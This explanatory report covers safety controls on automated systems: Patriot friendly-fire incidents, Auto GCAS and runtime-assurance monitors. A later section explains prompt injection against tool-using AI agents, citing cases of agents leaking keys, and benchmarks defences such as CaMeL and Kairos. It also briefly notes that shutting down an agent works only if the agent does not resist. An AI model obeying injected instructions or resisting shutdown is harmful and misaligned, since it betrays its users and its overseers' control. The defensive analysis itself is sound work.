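An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war the Army would have accepted almost any risk of error, so it made sense to let the computer run the battle.

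Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles share the sky and are easier to confuse. Hawley calls its logic "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking over completely.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was delighted with the results. Its confidence rested on a disputed record. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a congressional panel later put the number at no more than 4 of 47.

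*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 the Army's guidance had made automatic mode the default. The Army had meanwhile reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote an unpublished paper in 1992 on the known dangers of automating air defence, but says his warnings had no effect.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success. None of the missiles did any damage.

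Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements were against friendly aircraft, so *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a friendly-fire rate of 18%. This is a share of engagements, not of all the aircraft Patriot detected. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights), so an error on just one sortie in 20,000 would lead to about two friendly engagements.

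The share of shots aimed at friendly aircraft depends on both the error rate and the number of enemy missiles. The table holds the error rate at one in 20,000 sorties and assumes that Patriot engages every enemy missile. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Situation | Enemy missiles | Friendly sorties | Friendly aircraft engaged | Friendly share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 2.05 | 19% |
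| Heavy missile attack | 900 | 41,000 | 2.05 | 0.2% |
| Heavy attack, few friendly flights | 900 | 4,100 | 0.2 | 0.02% |

A system that is acceptable in a heavy missile attack can therefore be alarming in a war where nearly everything in the sky is friendly. To keep friendly aircraft below 1% of its targets in Iraq, Patriot could have mistakenly engaged no more than about one in 450,000 friendly sorties. The Defense Science Board likewise criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not Iraq, where the system faced more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

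Sorties are only a rough measure of how often Patriot could have made a mistake. About 60 Patriot units were operating, and the Board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was much lower than one in 20,000. The rate is also an average, and an aircraft with broken identification equipment was in far more danger than the others.

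### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot system classified the jet as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which friendly aircraft normally answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

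The British inquiry found a long series of failures. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of what other units could see. The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered models from all over the world, and a descending jet fit it.

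According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, although Hawley's 2007 report says less than ten seconds. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A person probably approved the shot at the Tornado. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement. If the Tornado incident was one of these, human confirmation did not prevent it.

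### How a precaution led to the second shootdown

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. Hawley describes how their precaution led to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April:

1. Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that they could not fire.
2. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The Army later attributed the false track to radar interference.
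3. The tactical director, who was in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a possible engagement.
4. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.
5. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, and it locked on to the F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

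The precaution failed because the effect of the launcher setting depended on the engagement mode.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

The director's order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, because someone would still have had to authorise the shot. In automatic mode, only standby kept the system from firing at the false track. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Both settings worked as designed, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

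Keeping launchers on standby also gave directors a reason to end the standby early. A launcher on standby is no use against a missile that is seconds away, so a careful director might well make it ready before deciding whether to fire. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have let crews ready a launcher without also permitting it to fire, but it would have slowed the response to a real missile.

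Other accounts of the shootdown differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. According to those findings, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed, and the centre ordered the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, according to which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently.

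Central Command's version can be reconciled with Hawley's if investigators treated the order to make the launchers ready as an order to fire. The operator's approval is harder to reconcile, because automatic mode does not require it. Hawley led the Army's study of the human errors behind the shootdowns and drew on classified reports, so his description of the settings deserves weight, even though he published it 14 years later. In each account, people accepted a false missile report.

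Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that Patriot radars stationed close together had picked up each other's signals and produced false targets. If so, the same interference could have misled both batteries, and the second battery's matching report added little evidence to the first.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, or to follow a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues use Patriot as an example of the second error.

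The Army had encouraged this bias. Hawley quotes a description of its air-defence culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little preparation. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the training courses never covered this. The work also made it hard to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

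Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A human check helps only if the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones. If an operator had been required to approve each of the 11 engagements in 2003, one who approved everything would have fired the same 11 shots slightly later. Like design C in the dental example, that check would have taken time and provided no protection. An operator who was suspicious but poorly informed might have stopped one of the two bad shots and one of the nine good ones, saving an aircraft but letting a missile through. Only an operator with better information or judgement than the computer could have saved aircraft without letting missiles through.

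This claim is a judgement based on long experience, not the result of an experiment. It is also hard to reconcile with Hawley's main remedy, longer training on difficult cases. He doubts that people can reliably watch an automated system for hours and then take over in seconds, and he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for such a job. If he is right, training can reduce the risk but cannot make the human check dependable. Another approach, runtime assurance, uses a simple automatic component to monitor the system.

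### The Navy's experience with Aegis

Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, has much the same modes as Patriot, including one that fires unless a person intervenes, but Kahn and colleagues explain that the Navy gives more weight to human judgement. Several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the identification equipment may malfunction, but also says they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. A Patriot crew following this rule would still have fired at the Tornado.

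People have made fatal mistakes with Aegis too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. Relying more on the computer's information could have prevented the disaster.

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at a second one. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over and did not know that the ship's identification system was malfunctioning. U.S. Fleet Forces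 Command partly blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation also found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain awareness of it. The Navy later spent $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

These incidents alone do not show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach was safer. Comparing them would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked without firing, and in what conditions. But the Gettysburg case shows that faulty identification equipment and poor joint training can lead to friendly fire even in a service that favours human judgement.

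### How much of the blame belongs to automation

The Defense Science Board named three main problems: identification equipment that performed "very poorly", weak links between Patriot and other air-defence systems, and Patriot's own procedures, displays and software. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, emphasised the first two, which also affected other systems, when MIT Technology Review asked about the shootdowns.

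Failed identification equipment explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The British inquiry concluded that a correct encrypted reply would have prevented the system from misclassifying the Tornado. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, however, the system fired at a missile that did not exist. A working transponder on a nearby jet would not necessarily have removed that false track.

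The battery that shot down the Tornado was badly isolated, and the inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped its crew. In the F/A-18 case, if Central Command's summary is correct, the batteries were connected well enough to reinforce each other's mistake. They needed another Patriot report less than they needed evidence from a different kind of source, such as the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft.

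Brookings argues that automation and its speed were probably sufficient to cause the Tornado's loss, but adds that other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. If a working transponder would have stopped the engagement, automation was not sufficient by itself. A more defensible conclusion is that automation made the other failures more dangerous, because it let a misidentification lead to a shot before anyone had looked for contrary evidence.

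*Machine Failing* (2024) places the decisive mistakes much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors receive detailed requirements at the start, and soldiers try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive. An earlier Patriot failure supports this argument. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia after a timing error had built up in a Patriot computer during long, continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

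Much of the danger in 2003 was avoidable without slowing Patriot's response to ballistic missiles. Narrower criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, working identification equipment and better training would all have helped, although they would have taken money and time. The trade-off was harder to avoid with the false ballistic missile, because waiting for more evidence could have exposed the error but could also have been fatal if the missile had been real.

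### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, first responded by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units now needed specific permission for every shot, and there is often no time to get it when a ballistic missile is approaching. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have reduced protection.

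The Army later revised Patriot's software and tried out a new command post, modelled on the room from which a Navy crew operates Aegis. Previously, two people in a van had decided when to fire. But when the Army tested these changes in 2006, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test could not show how much the new design had helped, because the crews lacked adequate training on it.

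The Army also began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. By 2017 the Army had still not made the training much longer, and Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

A later Army manual, which Brookings describes, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, where a person decides whether to fire. Crews still typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This preserves speed where it matters most, but the choice of mode depends on the system identifying the target correctly. In 2003 Patriot labelled both aircraft as missiles, so this rule alone would not have protected them.

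## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a control built not to get in the way

The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16 fighters in 2014. In this system a computer supervises a person, the reverse of the arrangement in Patriot. Auto GCAS stays inactive while the pilot flies, takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and returns them once the danger has passed.

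Automatic ground collision avoidance is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot who is disoriented, distracted or unconscious flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these accidents cause 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Older systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that such systems tend to give false alarms and cannot help a pilot who has passed out.

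*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He did not respond to the cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. During the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

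### How the system knows when to act

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions, divides the design into a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now and compares it with ground heights stored on board. While that path clears the ground by more than a set margin, the recovery can wait, even if the jet is diving steeply. When the clearance shrinks to that margin, the controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

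A fighter needs only one escape manoeuvre because it has enough thrust to climb out of most dangerous situations. Transport and light aircraft climb poorly but can turn tightly at their lower speeds, so versions for them also consider climbing turns to the left and right. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular rule for such systems, which is to wait until only one escape manoeuvre still works and then fly it just before it is too late.

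### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements, and they put the system's purpose at the bottom.

| Priority | Requirement | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | No recovery during aerial refuelling or after a relevant sensor fails; the pilot can interrupt a recovery |
| 2 | Do not impede the pilot | No recovery during landing; the pilot can turn the system off or choose a lower level of protection |
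| 3 | Avoid collisions | Recover when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a safety margin |

The top requirement exists because a faulty recovery could cause a crash. If the sensors wrongly showed the aircraft upside down, the system's attempt to pull up might fly it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing when its data are suspect, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it.

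The second requirement outranks the third because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough to make pilots do so. Suppose that a cautious version would prevent 99% of crashes but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off on four flights in ten, while a less intrusive version would prevent 95% and stays on. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, the cautious version prevents only 59% of them. (These figures are invented.)

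### Measuring a nuisance

To set the timing, the developers had to find out when a recovery would annoy a pilot. Earlier efforts had measured this by height above the ground. The Auto GCAS team used time instead, because a height that is comfortable in level flight may be too low for recovery from a steep dive. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run, the pilots rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The anxiety ratings helped show whether a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

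The team derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from these flights. If the aircraft is within 1.5 seconds of the point where even its best recovery would scrape the ground, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an automatic recovery is not a nuisance. The system has to act within this interval, which Lyons and colleagues call the nuisance budget, because an earlier recovery would annoy the pilot and a later one would fail.

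The 1.5-second budget also limits how much error the system can tolerate. At 400 knots an aircraft covers about 310 metres in that time. If it is flying straight at a mountainside, a 100-metre allowance for errors in the map or the aircraft's position uses up about a third of the budget.

Auto GCAS reduces performance so little because pilots almost never need those last 1.5 seconds for their work. The main exception is deliberate flying at very low altitude, where the trade-off remains. For this, pilots can select a mode with smaller safety margins, which causes fewer unwanted recoveries but gives less protection.

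Some early unwanted recoveries were avoidable. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that a 2010 test project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude margins to protect against more crashes and reduce unwanted recoveries. If both improved, the earlier version was not yet on the trade-off frontier, where improving one means giving up some of the other.

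Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's avoidance of false alarms contributed most to their trust. The pilots also liked the familiar manoeuvre and the two arrows on their display that come together as a recovery approaches. The pilots were experienced and the study had no comparison group, so it is only modest evidence about ordinary squadrons. Lyons and colleagues also warn of a form of risk compensation, in which pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they dared before.

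### Lives saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither count is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each organisation last updated its figures.

Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is more credible than usual here because the system is designed to wait until after an alert pilot would have acted. The FAA VAIL Project also reports that the F-16 had no controlled flight into terrain in the eight years after installation. The often-quoted figure of 98% is the share of past accidents that the designers expected the system to prevent, and the dozen or so saves are too few to confirm it.

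Auto GCAS may also save far more money than it costs. Air Combat Command reports an estimate of $65 in aircraft preserved for every dollar spent, but a supporter of the system made this forecast to win approval for it. The Air Force fitted Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers are next.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

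The monitor does not depend on the pilot being human. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for any system in which a simple, checked component monitors a complex one and takes over when the system is about to cross a safety limit. The complex component can be a person, a neural network or a program that nobody fully understands.

Runtime assurance lets engineers use controllers that nobody could otherwise approve. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour, and a billion flight hours is more than 114,000 years of continuous flying. Testing alone cannot show that a neural network meets that standard. Engineers instead concentrate their proof on the monitor and the fallback, and they don't have to repeat it each time someone improves the complex controller.

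The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha set out its principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". As Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, explains, the aim is to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. It has three parts:

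- a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified
- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified
- a rule for switching between them

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller runs new, complex software, and its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

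Sha also says engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, and that the backup runs on time and works correctly despite those faults.

### When a switch is early enough

The backup controller has to act before the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish between two sets of states, where a state is everything that matters about the system at one moment, such as its position and speed. The allowed set contains every state that breaks no limit now. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

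The switching rule looks one step ahead:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the current state, *u*<sub>des</sub> is the complex controller's desired command, *u*<sub>b</sub> is the backup's command, *C*<sub>S</sub> is the safe set, and *F* predicts the next state. If the desired command would leave the system in the safe set, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

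A system that starts in the safe set never leaves it, because each step either passes the check or uses the backup, which by definition keeps the system in the set. This holds however bad the complex controller's commands are, provided that *F* is accurate.

An aircraft's full safe set is usually too complicated to calculate in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted next state and check that it reaches a condition known to be safe without breaking a limit on the way. That condition could be standing still for a car or a clear circular path for an aircraft. Auto GCAS likewise simulates its recovery during flight.

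### A worked example: braking before a wall

Suppose a driverless car approaches a wall at a steady speed *v*, and a monitor checks ten times a second whether to apply the brakes. The car can safely continue until the next check if its distance from the wall, *d*, satisfies

$$d \ge 0.1v + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The first term is the distance the car covers before the next check, and the second is its stopping distance when the brakes slow it by *a* metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *a* equal to 8, the car needs 2 + 25 = 27 metres.

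If the monitor doesn't have exact values for speed or braking, it has to use the worst possible ones. The last column below shows how fast the car may go if its sensors can detect only what is within 27 metres ahead.

| What the monitor knows | Braking must start, at 20 m/s | Top speed with 27 m of view |
|---|---|---|
| Exact speed and braking | 27.0 m from the wall | 20.0 m/s |
| Speed to within 1 m/s | 29.7 m | 19.0 m/s |
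| Braking is between 6 and 8 m/s² | 35.3 m | 17.4 m/s |
| Both uncertainties | 38.9 m | 16.4 m/s |

With both uncertainties, the car loses 18% of its top speed. Most of this loss is unnecessary on a good road, where a car that starts braking 38.9 metres from the wall will stop with more than 10 metres to spare. A sensor measuring the road's grip could raise the limit from 16.4 to 19.0 metres per second on good roads without making the car less safe. Part of the performance lost to control is therefore due to a lack of information.

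The guarantee also depends on its assumptions being true. If ice reduces the braking to 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that starts braking at the last permitted check can still hit the wall at about 5.6 metres per second.

Abrupt braking also wears out parts and alarms passengers. An alternative called active set invariance filtering changes the desired command as little as the limit allows. It would slow the car gradually as the wall came closer. In simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, the filter gave a smoother ride but kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on its robots over the internet, uses this kind of filter to prevent collisions without checking each program in advance.

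Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". This is a fair description of Auto GCAS, but the car shows that the claim is too strong as a general rule. They also list drawbacks, including more components that can fail, more testing and more places for an attacker to get in. They advise against the method when a simple controller could do the whole job.

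### Shields for controllers that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. On a real machine, the early mistakes could be expensive. Developers can penalise dangerous behaviour by subtracting from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to choose, and no penalty guarantees that the program will avoid the behaviour.

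*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied runtime assurance to this problem. A shield can remove unsafe actions from the list of options before the program chooses, or it can replace the chosen action, but only if that action is unsafe. If the program controls a water tank, a shield could rule out opening the inlet when the tank might overflow. In both cases someone has to supply a simplified model of how the environment behaves, and the protection depends on how accurate that model is.

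A shield can help an agent learn as well as restrict it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared shields of different strictness with unshielded training in small grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid lava or a pursuer. According to the paper, a shield built for the worst the pursuer could do frees the agent to learn its task, because the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture. But software can automatically generate an exact model of a grid world, which it can't do for a road or a battlefield. A worst-case shield may also forbid moves that would be safe against an ordinary opponent.

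Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing how much different monitors reduce performance by measuring how long the backup is in control, how much it changes the commands and how large the safe set is. These measures can miss a failure of the whole task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier filters mostly check for local dangers such as collisions. A car could pass every such check and still be unable to reach its next checkpoint with its remaining resources. The framework therefore also tests whether the car could still complete its mission after a command.

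Aircraft flown by AI make these questions practical. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62, a modified F-16, relied on an infrared sensor to steer itself into position to intercept a real T-38 jet. The standards body ASTM International published its first standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft in 2017 and a second version in 2021.

When a system enforces several limits, the fallback for one can violate another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. A modular system that deals with the most urgent danger first may save the aircraft by crossing the boundary. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it takes much more time and money to develop.

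### Whether the method works outside physical control

Runtime assurance needs a limit that someone can write down, sensors that show how close the system is to that limit, and a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor might trigger it. Flying near the ground meets these conditions unusually well, but a sceptic could object that most software tasks do not meet them.

Sha's own illustration is a counterexample, because it involves no machinery. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program for sorting a list but not a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, block it from adding, deleting or changing any, and set a time limit. A quick pass through the list then shows whether it is in order. If it is not, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, and in the worst case the user waits for the time limit and then for the slow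 sort. Stock exchanges use a similar safeguard when they halt trading because the S&P 500 share index has fallen past set levels.

Digital tasks can therefore qualify, but sorting is an easy case because "in order" has an exact meaning and is quick to check. The dental assistant from the start of this report has a harder job. A limit of 50 messages an hour would be easy to enforce and would have stopped most of the 300 wrong reminders. But a rule that it must never mislead a patient is hard to enforce, because nobody can write a formula for what counts as misleading, and it depends partly on what the patient already believes. Even sending nothing as a fallback could hurt someone who is waiting for an urgent test result. Switching off a more capable general-purpose agent is a dependable fallback only if the agent does not resist.

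The objection is therefore right about many of the most important limits, though not about all digital work. Attackers make the problem harder because they can study a written rule and search for harmful actions it allows, whereas brakes vary within a range that engineers can measure. Auto GCAS has a related weakness because it relies on satellite navigation and a stored map. Anyone able to falsify either could cause a needless climb or prevent a necessary one.

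## AI agents with tools: usefulness against protection from hijacking

An AI agent that reads email is easier to mislead than Auto GCAS, because anyone can send the agent a message. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a message or web page, and the agent obeys it. Any agent that both reads material from strangers and can take actions is at risk. Some defences stop nearly all the injections in standard tests, but one of the strictest has also cut the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes by more than half.

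### How a message becomes an order

An agent combines a language model, a program that reads and produces text, with software that turns some of the model's output into actions, such as sending a message or paying a bill. Developers call each available action a tool. The model receives its owner's request and the contents of every email or web page it opens as one continuous stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes prompt injection to this mixing. Willison, the programmer who named the attack, knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in another.

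An agent already has its owner's permissions, so an attacker who hijacks it doesn't have to break into anything. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) lists recent cases. Text in a code repository led a coding assistant to send out private login keys, and calendar invitations made other assistants act against their users' wishes. Several of these attacks exploited no software flaw.

Each new data source makes an agent more useful but also gives outsiders another place to insert malicious instructions. Each new tool lets the agent do more, whether for its owner or for an attacker. An agent with three sources that outsiders can write to and four tools that can do harm has 12 combinations of source and tool that an attacker could use to cause damage. Adding one more of each raises the number to 20.

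The most dangerous agents read text from strangers, have access to private data and can send information out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a rule that lets an agent read anything but blocks outgoing email once outside text and sensitive data have mixed. The rule stopped the attack in all five trials without harming the ordinary task, but five trials are very few. The rule would also stop an AI assistant at a dental practice from answering patients' emails, because it has to read them and look up the patients' records before it can reply.

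### How AgentDojo measures the trade-off

The standard test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office with email and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. In each case, the test hides the attacker's instruction in something the agent will read during its task.

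Afterwards, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

In 2024 the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks on GPT-4o in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because attackers there control much of what the agent reads. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions correctly.

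### Training, filtering and restriction

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. This doesn't rule out any task in advance, but it doesn't guarantee protection against new attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, let through 1.9% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. On the more open-ended tasks of *AgentDyn* (2026), it let through 9.0%, and the share of tasks it completed fell from about 80% to 53.4%.

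Filters inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block whatever looks like an attack, which sometimes includes harmless content. Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 63%.

Restriction by design limits what untrusted text can influence, even if the text deceives the model. The simplest version, a tool filter, makes the agent choose its tools before it reads anything. An agent that has chosen only tools for reading email can't then send any. But in 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a tool filter on the banking tasks. The filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.3% to zero, but it also cut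 the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 25.0%.

Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82.7% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the owner's request after outside text | 87.6% | 63.7% | 44.6% |
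| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 81.7% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| Injection detector | Filters what the agent reads | 40.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% |
| Progent | Restricts tool use to rules derived from the task | 78.2% | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance and tracks data | 38.0% | 40.7% | 0.2% |
| Kairos | Holds doubtful actions for review | 85.1% | 69.5% | 2.7% |

The detector completed fewer than half as many tasks as Kairos and let through more attacks, so it is a bad choice on this test, like design C in the dental example. CaMeL and Kairos are both on the frontier, because CaMeL stops more attacks and Kairos completes more tasks.

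### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and others, Google DeepMind, 2025) builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent's work between two language models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text.

Suppose Maria tells her assistant, "Send Bob the contract he asked for. His address is in his last email."

1. A planning model reads Maria's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds an address in it, fetches the contract and sends it to that address.
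2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a second model that has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. The planning model never sees the email or the address.
3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may read it. Anything derived from that data inherits the labels, so an address taken from an outside email counts as outside data.
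4. Before the contract goes out, the interpreter checks a policy, a rule that allows or forbids an action based on the labels. Here the policy allows sending only to an address that Maria already trusts. Otherwise, the system blocks the message or asks her.

| What the email contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bob's usual address, which Maria trusts | The assistant sends the contract |
| An order to forward Maria's other files | Nothing, because the plan has no such step |
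| An attacker's address in place of Bob's | The assistant blocks the message or asks Maria |
| Bob's real new address | The assistant blocks the message or asks Maria |

The fixed plan blocks the order to forward files but not the false address, because the plan includes sending to whatever address the email contains. The policy therefore has to block the false address. But Bob's real new address has the same labels as the attacker's, and a rule that depends only on labels has to treat them alike, so Maria loses some convenience even when there is no attack.

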